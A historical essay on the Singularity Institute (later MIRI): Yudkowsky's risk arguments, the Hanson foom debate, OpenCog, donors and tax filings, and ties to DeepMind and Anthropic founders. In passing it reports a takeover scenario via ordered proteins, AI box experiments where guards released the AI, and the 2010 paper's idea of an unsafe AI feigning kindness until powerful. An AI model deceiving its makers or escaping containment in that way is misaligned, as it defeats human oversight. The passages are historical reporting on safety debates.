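| 0.9994 | About 1,670 improvements in all, and then the process dies out |
| 1.0006 | Endless growth, with the number per round doubling about every 1,160 rounds |

These outcomes follow if the average stays constant, but it might fall, since the easiest improvements probably come first. The reactor shows only that such a threshold can exist. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not calculate the average for AI, though he thought sharp jumps were more likely than not.

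Yudkowsky guessed that a very fast AI able to predict how proteins fold could develop nanotechnology in about a week by ordering custom proteins from laboratories. It could kill people without hating them, since they "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Yudkowsky sorted responses to the risk from AI by how many people had to cooperate. Halting AI development would require everyone, which he thought impossible. Laws and professional norms needed only a majority, but they would fail if a single defector could destroy the world. If the first AI to pass some threshold settled the future, one group could in principle save everyone. It would have to get Friendly AI right on its first attempt, before anybody with lower standards built an AI. He also thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to change world politics. If there was no sudden jump in AI's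 intelligence, the group could switch to helping most builders make their AIs friendly.

He considered making people more intelligent first and letting them solve the problem, but he expected biology to take too long. He wrote that he might change jobs if somebody found an easier and safer method.

The chapter reached ordinary computer scientists through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. According to Timelines, the third edition, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes the textbook's summary of Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start.

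### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, attacked the idea of a sudden jump in November and December 2008, in a debate on his blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky also wrote. MIRI later collected the posts as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their word for the jump.)

Hanson thought machines could transform the economy, but he doubted that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. In his post "What Core Argument?" he guessed that an AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world would need its abilities to grow by a factor of more than 10^20, or some sixty doublings. In Yudkowsky's scenario, this would take about a week, or one doubling every two or three hours, while the world economy takes about fifteen years to double.

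Hanson argued that self-improvement is nothing new. Toolmakers have always used their tools to make better ones, but returns diminish, rivals copy the tools, and the gains spread through trade. He imagined asking investors to fund a company called UberTool, which would keep its best tools to itself, use them to make better ones, and so dominate the world. He compared the plan to the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools that would make it better at building tools, and produced the mouse but did not gain that kind of dominance.

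Yudkowsky summarized his side that December in *What I Think, If Not Why*, writing that he expected a fast, local rise in ability, over weeks or hours instead of years or decades. He had argued in the risk chapter that evolution had worked on our ancestors at a roughly steady pace, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. Hanson did not see why this should be a better guide to AI than the history of economic growth.

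Their underlying disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. If it depends on a few deep insights about design, one team might find the last of them and pull far ahead. If it depends on a great mass of knowledge and small techniques, as Hanson thought, no team could gather it all alone, and each team's advances would help the others. In that case, there may be no first AI that settles everything, and the institute would have much less reason to build the first one itself.

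### Looking for people who could do the work

The institute lacked the researchers it needed. In April 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that he needed very bright programmers. He hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. According to Timelines, this plan presumably became the Sequences, a long series of essays he posted mostly on Overcoming Bias after Hanson started it in November 2006. In February 2009, he used them as the starting material for LessWrong.

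Teaching people to reason was an unusual way to recruit engineers, but it fitted Yudkowsky's view that the main danger was builders who wrongly believed they understood their AI. If he was right, the institute needed people who were good at noticing their own mistakes. In its list of achievements for 2009, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many participants in its new Visiting Fellows programme had first heard of it there. The institute was describing its own success, but the fellows did produce work. One of them, Carl Shulman, had known Yudkowsky's ideas since at least 2005, when he volunteered as the guard in Yudkowsky's third "AI box" experiment and, like the first two guards, let the AI out.

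### What the charity told the tax authority

The charity's annual Form 990 had a line for its main purpose. Timelines transcribes four versions for the years to 2015:

| Years | What the institute would develop or bring about | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Nothing further stated |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Support "novel research" and foster a research community for AGI and for "Safe and Friendly Artificial Intelligence" |
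| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Support research, foster a community for "safe Artificial General Intelligence", and "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" |
| 2013–2015 (as MIRI) | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | Do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" |

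The form did not reflect Yudkowsky's change of mind for about four years. The word "safe" first appeared in 2007, although "Friendly" had been there from the start. The 2010 version was the first to mention human survival. It also replaced a promise to develop an AI with a promise to develop the theory and particulars of one, and limited the community the institute wanted to foster to *safe* AGI. In 2013 building became the last item on a list, to be done only if necessary, and no version mentions slowing anyone else's work on AI.

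Yudkowsky had not insisted that the institute build the AI itself, and in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) he said it didn't have to come from MIRI's basement. But he had never had much hope of handing safety results to a random project that was about to destroy the world, because he thought a safe project would need to be far more concerned with safety, from the ground up, than any he could see.

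### OpenCog and the "Scary Idea"

The institute's next steps fit the 2007 wording, which referred to a community for AGI in general. That year it made Ben Goertzel its director of research. He had been trying to build AGI since before his company Webmind failed in 2001. In 2008 the institute and his new company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Novamente also gave the project software developed between 2001 and 2007. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, funded eleven interns.

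The institute was thus funding an AGI project whose code anybody could copy and extend, two years after its leading researcher had warned against people who assemble working parts without a deep understanding of the whole. Goertzel described the arrangement in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. His title gave him little authority outside OpenCog, since other people directed the rest of the institute's research, and occasional talk of working more closely came to nothing. He thought this was normal for a small start-up. The arrangement looks more like two separate projects within one institute than a considered strategy.

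The arrangement ended soon after Tyler Emerson, the executive director, left in early 2009. Under the new president, Michael Vassar, the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up the title in 2010 and stayed on as an adviser. He still credited the institute with getting OpenCog started.

He wrote the essay because people influenced by the institute had filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail before it killed everyone. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could find no clear argument for it, so he reconstructed one:

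1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a rapid and unstoppable rise in its intelligence is fairly likely.
4. Unless that rise starts from a provably friendly design, it will probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

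Goertzel found the first step reasonably plausible. He disputed the second, arguing that human values have changed throughout history and proved robust. He accepted that a rapid rise was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously matched a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He thought nobody yet knew the odds for the last step. He also did not believe in proofs of safety, because they describe ideal computers, physicists keep revising physics, and nobody can define "safe" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He called CEV "incredibly infeasible".

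He wanted to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behave and let humanity decide what to do next, which might include a pause. He worried more about nasty people misusing early AGIs. He also thought that delaying AGI would harm people, because AGI could cure diseases, and joked that if his critics could accuse him of a holocaust, he could accuse them of killing his grandma.

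Readers on LessWrong replied that Goertzel had misplaced the burden of proof. One argued that if small errors in an AI's goals lead to disaster, builders need a precise understanding of those goals, whether or not anyone can supply it. Another doubted that Nick Bostrom rejected the Scary Idea, as Goertzel had claimed. In January 2012, Goertzel discussed the question again with the institute's new director in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). One reader did not see how Goertzel could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything we value, yet not understand why his own project alarmed people.

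Goertzel expected to learn from weak AIs how strong ones would behave. If he could, his plan was ordinary good science and the institute was demanding the impossible. But if a weak AI's good behaviour reveals little about a strong one, his AI toddlers and butlers might all behave well and he would still not know whether it was safe to go on. He was right that the institute had not shown disaster to be highly likely, as opposed to merely possible. But his plan had no test for an AI that behaves well only while it is weak.

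### Why not a treaty?

The institute described that possibility that year in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that an unsafe AI might pretend to be kind until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it before it could reach its goals. They briefly rejected Bill Joy's call for global restrictions, arguing that the enormous benefits a well-designed AI could bring, and the advantage over competitors, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce".

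This explains why a country might want to cheat, but not whether others would catch it. The paper also suggested that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting new insights, which inspectors cannot count as they count missiles. It still called for research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

Their main proposal was still to develop Friendly AI. They compared an AI that protects its own goals to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. They wanted computer scientists to study designs for AIs that keep their goals while rewriting themselves, and neuroscientists to investigate copying human brains into computers as another possible route. They wrote that the institute was too small to do all this itself, but that it could "get the ball rolling".

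## Who paid for the institute and what it had to sell, 2000–2022

When the institute wrote in 2010 that it was too small to carry out its own proposals, its income was about $915,000 a year. The claim that fear of AI is a sales pitch mostly doesn't fit the institute, which was small and had no AI product to make look powerful. But it did sell tickets to a conference, and like any charity it had to persuade people to pay its staff.

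### The plan to be rich on the side

Yudkowsky rejected venture capital in *The Plan to Singularity* mainly because it was slow. By the time a start-up had gone public and he could turn to the real project, he wrote, "the planet will probably have fried". He also expected investors to insist on keeping the code private, which would give him ten paid developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. And he thought they would dislike the project's purpose, because "we aren't trying to make a profit" but to bring about the end of the human condition.

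He did not object to profit as a side effect. He imagined a company called Crimson Headgear (a play on Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux system) that would sell CDs and technical help for Flare, his free programming language. Other firms would train Flare programmers and find them jobs. Private companies could also sell by-products of the AI work, such as a program to teach children mathematics. He thought many Singularitarians would serve the cause better if they were "filthy rich", and he mentioned a well-known programmer whose 0.3% share of a Linux company had turned out to be worth $36 million.

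In 2000, when the institute was urging people to build AI quickly, its founders stood to gain if their AI project became an industry. That prospect faded later that year, when the institute gave up its plan for an open-source industry, and ended when it cancelled Flare in 2003.

Yudkowsky expected donors to pay for the institute itself, and he sketched what it could do with different sums:

| Money available | What the institute could do |
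|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Gain legal status as a charity and look for a donor |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | Employ at least two developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on the AI |
| About $10 million | Hire development teams and writers, and hold conventions |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | "Definitely" reach the Singularity, and perhaps beat the nanowar |

He called these guesses and said he had found little information about what charities cost to run. His main yardstick was the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity that spent $404,000 in 1997.

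He saw no point in membership fees, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. Foundations would pay only for projects they liked, while a rich individual might let the institute choose. His main strategy was to find one donor wealthy enough that the institute need not worry about money, and then to become "the charity of choice for every technomillionaire".

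Yudkowsky thought that promises of eternal life or infinite wealth would not convert people who found such things unnatural, and that writers should appeal to ideals such as "the holiness of creating a new mind unmarred by hate". He thought it fair to let readers become enthusiastic about the good outcome before they learned about the risks, but unethical to use that enthusiasm to convince them there were no risks. When the institute began accepting tax-deductible donations in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told potential donors that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity".

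### Twenty years of accounts

Brian and Sabine Atkins were the institute's main funders in its early years, with help from other individuals. The technology millionaires came later. The fullest study of the early tax returns is Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), which he wrote to decide whether to donate. By his calculation, the institute had about $32,450 left at the end of 2004. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants rather than a salary.

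ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives figures from the Form 990 filings for 2010 onwards. All amounts here are in thousands of dollars, and "pay" adds together what the institute spent on executives and on other staff:

| Year | Total income | Gifts | Sales of services | Spending | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915 | 756 | 159 | 645 | 201 |
| 2011 | 946 | 664 | 282 | 956 | 321 |
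| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,006 | 295 | 1,314 | 428 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1,329 | 1 | 702 | 301 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 1,238 | 7 | 948 | 438 |
| 2015 | 1,659 | 1,584 | 22 | 1,653 | 629 |
| 2016 | 2,359 | 2,278 | 13 | 1,765 | 945 |
| 2017 | 5,938 | 5,846 | 12 | 2,123 | 1,166 |
| 2018 | 5,708 | 5,519 | 30 | 3,661 | 1,942 |
| 2019 | 4,757 | 4,548 | 13 | 6,050 | 3,213 |
| 2020 | 7,840 | 7,629 | 13 | 7,716 | 4,114 |
| 2021 | 25,558 | 25,771 | 10 | 6,805 | 3,977 |
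| 2022 | 1,907 | 1,599 | 11 | 5,329 | 3,540 |

(Gifts exceed total income in 2014 and 2021 because the institute lost money on assets it sold.)

For most of its first fifteen years, the institute was very small. It grew only after 2016, more than a decade after it turned from building AGI to warning about it.

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered an embezzlement at the institute, which later made her its chief compliance officer. The institute reported a loss of $118,803, equal to more than a quarter of the $432,139 in gifts listed on its return for that year. It blamed two former employees. According to Timelines, it won judgments in 2012 that ordered both to repay everything, but by that July it had recovered only several thousand dollars. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute by then, admitted that it had hardly monitored its funds.

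### The thing it did sell

The "sales of services" in 2010, 2011 and 2012 came from the Singularity Summit. The institute held the first one at Stanford in May 2006 with Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known optimist about the Singularity. Kurzweil sat on the institute's board for a time. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Wikipedia article, puts the attendance at 1,300.

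The Summit's official purpose was to make people take the subject seriously. The theme of the 2007 event was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Emerson (2007) invited people to it in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, and asked for only $50. He explained that such events usually cost hundreds of dollars and that the institute wanted a large audience. Reinhart thought the Summit was free until 2008, but he also found that the institute's conference income began in 2007. That year's Summit cost $101,577 to run.

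Ticket buyers heard both warnings and optimism. At the 2009 Summit in New York, Yudkowsky spoke on "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", while Ben Goertzel, then still the institute's director of research, described a route to beneficial AGI through virtual pets and robot children.

Reinhart found that the Summit first made a surplus in 2010. Ticket sales and sponsorship brought in 17% of the institute's income that year, 30% in 2011 and 18% in 2012. These figures are before costs, so the profit was much smaller. Reinhart thought the institute benefited more from the publicity and from the future donors who met one another there.

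On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that Kurzweil had helped to start, announced that it had acquired the Summit from the institute. The filings don't give the price, but the institute reported $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, and none in 2010 or 2011. If most of this came from the Summit, the institute sold it for more than two years of ticket and sponsorship income, a good price for an event with thin profits. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because the Summit had been "always off-topic" for the institute. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its old form. Eight weeks after the sale, the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name.

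Between 2007 and 2012, the institute's product was a conference about AI rather than an AI system. Fear of AI did not obviously make the conference more valuable, and the organisation that wanted to buy it was more optimistic than the institute.

### The donors, in order

Here are the main donors and dates from Timelines, with the 2007 gifts from Reinhart:

| When | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
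| From July 2000 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Most of the early money |
| December 2005 – February 2006 | Peter Thiel | Up to $100,000, matching other people's gifts |
| 2007 | Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell | $125,000, $123,000 and $75,000 |
| December 2010 – January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Up to $125,000, matching other people's gifts |
| January 2014 | Jed McCaleb | $500,000 in XRP, a cryptocurrency |
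| From August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | More than $14.7 million by July 2022 |
| May 2021 | An anonymous donor and Vitalik Buterin | About $15.6 million and $4.4 million in cryptocurrency |

The Open Philanthropy total is from the EA Forum's entry on MIRI. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that works with the foundation Good Ventures. Tallinn helped develop Skype, Evans was a software entrepreneur, and Buterin invented the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Thiel and Tallinn also held stakes in the AI company DeepMind.

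MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counts 4,488 distinct donors since 2000 and names or describes ten who have given at least $500,000. Four of the ten made their money in cryptocurrency or invested in it. The Atkinses are not among the ten, so they probably gave less than $500,000, but the institute had hardly any other funding when they gave.

Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, and Thiel's first gift came at the end of 2005. Technology investors therefore cannot have paid for the change, and nobody has produced evidence that Yudkowsky expected them to. In 2000 he had instead expected the Singularity itself to be the cause that won over Silicon Valley.

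The Atkinses, by contrast, supported the institute both before and after the change. They influenced it in one way, because Yudkowsky felt he could not honestly take Brian Atkins's money while keeping quiet about the danger. That pushed him towards caution, but he does not describe any pressure from Atkins.

It is harder to say whether the new message attracted the later money. When Thiel made his first gift, the charity was still telling the tax authority that it meant to create an AI, so he was backing a plan to build AI as well as concern about its dangers. By then the institute had also hired Tyler Emerson, in 2004, whose work included fundraising, and had moved in 2005 to the Bay Area, where the rich technologists were. At the end of 2004, after four years of promoting one message or the other, it had almost no money. The move and the fundraising may have mattered more than the institute's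 views on AI.

Tallinn was more clearly paying for a warning. In a 2011 conversation, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked him whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly (GiveWell 2011). Tallinn said he knew little of its research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, and said it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

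### What a charity without a product can want

A warning can therefore be worth money to the person who gives it, and the institute needed donors. Suppose a hypothetical institute spends $1 million a year and this lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With seven billion people alive, that saves an expected 7,000 lives, at about $143 each. A donor who believes those numbers will find few better uses for the money. But nobody can observe whether the chance fell by one in a million or not at all, so a charity working on extinction has a strong incentive to make the stakes sound large, and donors cannot easily check whether their money reduces the risk.

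GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) shows how little information an interested outsider had about the institute. Readers had asked several times what a donation to the institute was worth. The post was written by someone who knew its work only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with its president, Michael Vassar. Two years later GiveWell decided not to recommend the institute.

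But large stakes cannot explain why the institute switched from building AGI to warning about it, since both messages had them. In its 2000 plan, the institute had already offered donors an end to death and a chance to prevent a nanowar, so it did not need to change its message to attract people drawn to enormous claims.

The belief that this group in particular could do the work safely is more likely to have been biased by the need for donations. If several laboratories could be trusted to build a good AI, a donor might as well support any of them, or none. In a summary of its work from about 2012, the Singularity Institute called itself "currently the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence". That was close to the truth, and it also gave donors a strong reason to support the institute.

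Three messages were open to the institute, and they do not pay equally well:

- **AI will be good, so hurry.** The institute then competes for money with every company that is also building AI.
- **AI will kill everyone unless somebody solves a hard problem, and we are working on it.** The institute has a cause of its own and a reason to exist for decades.
- **AI will kill everyone, and nobody, including us, knows how to prevent it except by not building it.** The institute's research is no longer worth much, and donors may prefer people who are good at politics.

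The second message is the one a self-interested charity would choose, and the institute held to it from about 2003 until 2020. The incentives therefore fit what the institute said in those years, which is a reason to examine its claims about its own importance with some care. The incentives do not show that the claims were false or that anybody made them for money.

Standing and recruits are incentives too. Yudkowsky lost some standing among AI researchers because of his caution, but he gained a much larger audience elsewhere. The institute reported that LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month. His novel-length *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which he began in 2010 to teach reasoning, brought in donors. When MIRI asked the people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, four named the story. Someone with a following like that has a strong reason not to announce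 a second time that he was wrong. This incentive seems to me stronger than the money because it grew every year, and it would have discouraged any later change of view, in either direction.

### What it cost to be cautious

Some of the institute's choices lost it money. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new research private by default. Its year-end fundraiser raised $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. Timelines reports that MIRI listed several possible reasons for the decline, including lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in tax law, and the secrecy, which made it harder for donors to judge the work. A charity that mainly wanted donations would have published more. But secrecy also protects weak research from criticism, so the policy could also have benefited the institute.

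Open Philanthropy, MIRI's biggest institutional donor, wanted to pay for research, not simply to reward alarming claims. It gave $500,000 in 2016 "despite our strong reservations about the technical research". It gave $3.75 million in 2017, after an outside machine learning expert wrote a very positive review of a MIRI paper on reasoning under logical uncertainty.

Late in 2020 MIRI reported that its main research had gone slowly and that it needed a new course. Five months later, when cryptocurrency prices were very high, it announced the largest gift in its history. The money probably came from an old supporter rather than someone drawn by MIRI's pessimism, because its list of top donors includes an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in both 2018 and 2021. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift a year until 2024.

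Gifts then fell sharply, to about $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $596,000 in 2024, according to ProPublica. These were the years when the institute took up the third message in public. Its reserves gave it less need to ask for money, so the fall doesn't reliably show what donors think of the message. Still, one would not expect such a fall if predicting doom were a good way to raise money.

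Yudkowsky's pay in the filings gives the suspicious reading some support. It rose gradually from $103,120 in 2014 to $188,233 in 2022. Some of his colleagues earned much more; in 2021 the institute paid the programmer Edward Kmett $599,902. Yudkowsky's pay then jumped to $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024, slightly more than all the gifts MIRI received that year. The filings contain no explanation for the jump. A critic can fairly say that he now earns a good living from warning about AI, but the jump came twenty years after he changed his mind, and the institute paid for it out of savings.

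### If the institute had kept its first message

If Yudkowsky had still believed in 2003 that any superintelligence would be good, the institute could have hired programmers as soon as it had the money and had code to show the people who kept asking for it. It could have let companies form around its software. It could also have kept the Summit, whose best-known speaker was already optimistic about superintelligence, and it would have suited the investors of 2006 at least as well as it did with a head researcher who said he was not ready to begin.

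This probably would not have made anyone rich. Goertzel kept to roughly that course, and his company Webmind failed. No small group was close to building an AGI, whether or not it had scruples about doing so.

The change gave the institute one lasting advantage. The plan of 2000 had a deadline of 2010, and anyone still promoting it in 2011 would have had to explain why neither the Singularity nor the war had arrived. A warning about unfriendly AI has no deadline and can be repeated for as long as nobody builds such an AI. That may be partly why the institute survived to receive Tallinn's money, but it is unlikely to have been Yudkowsky's motive in 2002, when the deadline was still eight years away.

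## How the institute influenced the founders of AI companies, 2006–2023

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both argued with the institute's people or its donors before their companies existed. Both thought the institute was going about safety the wrong way. Surviving transcripts and comment threads show what the two men took from the institute and what they rejected.

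Legg commented on Yudkowsky's confession of 30 September 2008, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg's PhD thesis had proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence. The thesis won him the Canadian Singularity Institute research prize, according to his TED AI speaker biography, *The Transformative Potential of AGI*, so he was probably familiar with the institute's circle.

### Legg's objection

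Legg summarized Yudkowsky's strategy as first finding an extremely robust solution to the Friendly AI problem, and only then building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because anybody who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that waited was unlikely to be first.

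Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who saw no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, thought safety researchers could study AGI designs to learn from them, as they might study statistics, but should not seriously try to build one. Yudkowsky replied that Legg's two steps were really one, because "Do the right thing" is not a module that can be added to an AI later. He told Legg to ignore his rivals and the time remaining, since having less time would not make the problem any easier.

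Legg was not persuaded. He wrote that the institute was one small group among many, and that it was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of them was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He aimed to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

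Nesov answered with a comparison to a 150-bit secret key. Somebody who knows the first 100 bits still faces about a quadrillion possible keys. Finding ten more bits at the last minute cuts that to about a trillion, but the key is still unknown. He thought some extra care with an AI that nobody understood would be just as useless.

Their underlying disagreement was about whether partial safety is worth anything, and some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose the institute has a 1% chance of building the first AGI and a 90% chance of making it safe if it does, which gives humanity a 0.9% chance of a good outcome. Suppose Legg joins a leading project with a 30% chance of being first. If he raises its chance of being safe from 1% to 5%, he adds 1.2 percentage points and does more good than the institute. If he raises it only to 2%, he adds 0.3 points and does less. Nesov thought that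 last-minute work would add practically nothing. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, thought it was common sense that there was a range of possible outcomes, not just pass or fail. Nobody in the thread had any evidence, because there was no AGI to test.

Nesov conceded that persuading the leading project of the danger would be worthwhile if the project then halted its launch and let a safety team do the work properly. By then he and Legg mostly disagreed about whether a project in the lead would stop.

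Yudkowsky similarly hoped that anyone able to build an AGI would understand enough to slow down first. He wrote that there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be, and still be that stupid", but admitted that he was generalising only from himself. A later commenter objected that intelligent people can have different values, citing oil executives who take risks with other people's lives. The commenter added that even a moral person may give way to institutional pressure.

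Events have supported the objection more than the hope. Legg understood the argument about as well as anybody outside the institute and took the danger seriously, but within two years he was trying to build AGI anyway. His work has also stayed consistent with what he said in 2008, since he leads DeepMind's technical AGI safety team.

### A chessboard in Thiel's living room

Legg started DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis. Hassabis and Legg had met at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a third-hand report that summarizes an interview with DeepMind's historian.

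Few investors were interested in AGI in 2010, but Peter Thiel, who already funded the institute, might be. The best account of how DeepMind's founders reached him is *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* report based on more than 80 interviews. According to the report, all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, and he introduced Hassabis to Thiel. At a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, Hassabis used the chessboard in the living room to start a conversation. He remarked that the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major backers.

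People usually connect the party with the institute's Singularity Summit, which Timelines dates to 14 and 15 August 2010 in San Francisco. The date fits, because DeepMind was at work by that autumn, but Metz and colleagues mention the party and the introduction without mentioning the Summit. Their evidence for the party includes Hassabis's memory of it thirteen years later, and they do not say who told them about the introduction. DT Next's *Doomsdai* and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeat the story, but may have it from the same people.

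Hassabis also said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting, so he had picked out Thiel long before the party. Yudkowsky's help got him the meeting. He might have met Thiel without it, though perhaps not as soon.

Accounts of DeepMind often name the institute's donor Jaan Tallinn beside Thiel as an early investor. Tallinn has corrected this, saying he took no part in the first round of funding. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Thiel had decided against investing more by late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream.

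It is harder to say how much of the institute's thinking Hassabis shared. Mallaby wrote that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but agreed that AI was most likely to be safe if a single project built it. He imagined a group of elite scientists working on it in a secluded research centre. His plan resembled Yudkowsky's 2006 argument that one careful group could in principle save everyone, whether or not Hassabis got the idea from the institute. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that by August 2026, when Hassabis was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind, he was saying that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity".

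According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to reduce the harms of AI, not to pause its development. Yudkowsky would have agreed in 2008 that understanding the risks was essential, but he thought people who understood them would not start building AGI yet.

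### Amodei and the bomb

The best evidence on Amodei is *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), a record of the telephone call on 10 May 2011 in which Karnofsky asked Tallinn what the institute's research had produced. Amodei joined the call, and both main speakers edited the record.

Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said he understood wanting to be careful about dangerous possibilities, but doubted the comparison. He thought the ideas of "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, he said, or it might look very different from the one expected, and actions meant to defuse it might even be the ones most likely to set it off.

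He also suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might find something in the next few years that changed everybody's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups instead. He told Karnofsky that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups like the institute, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of between two and five. Tallinn, one of the institute's main donors, therefore favoured companies that built AGI, as long as they cared about safety.

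In October 2013 Amodei questioned Yudkowsky in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He imagined that Google had built a system that could see about as well as a person, using statistical methods whose inner workings nobody could follow, and asked whether it would already be too unsafe to put inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use it, because a system that only recognises things does not decide what to do. He was much more worried about parts that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI itself. He thought that someone who built a large AI first and tried to make it friendly afterwards might reuse some of the pieces but probably not the overall design.

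Amodei did not see why safety had to shape a system from its lowest level. He thought an AI with an opaque vision module could probably learn the module's limitations for itself. This was close to Legg's view that safety researchers should work with the AI that people were actually going to build.

Amodei was at OpenAI from its beginning and led its work on the language model GPT-3. Metz and colleagues report that he thought the company's 2019 deal with Microsoft was too commercial, and that he and others tried to persuade the board to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic. Metz and colleagues connect him with effective altruism, a movement that included some of Yudkowsky's readers. But the link from the institute to Anthropic is the weakest of the three. Amodei had known the institute's argument for ten years,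 but his recorded opinions of it were sceptical.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Elon Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI, met Hassabis about two years after the chess party, at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund. Musk told him that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

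A warning about AI thus led directly to an investment in building it. But the warning came from Hassabis, who was raising money.

DeepMind's founders then sold the company to Google for $650 million. They had demanded that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself, and according to Mallaby he turned against Hassabis when his bid failed.

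At his birthday party in July 2015, Musk argued late into the night with Google's Larry Page, who looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing and the best one winning. Musk said machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. The new board first met on 14 August at Musk's company SpaceX. Later that year Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI. Hassabis felt that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at the board meeting and then used them to double-cross him.

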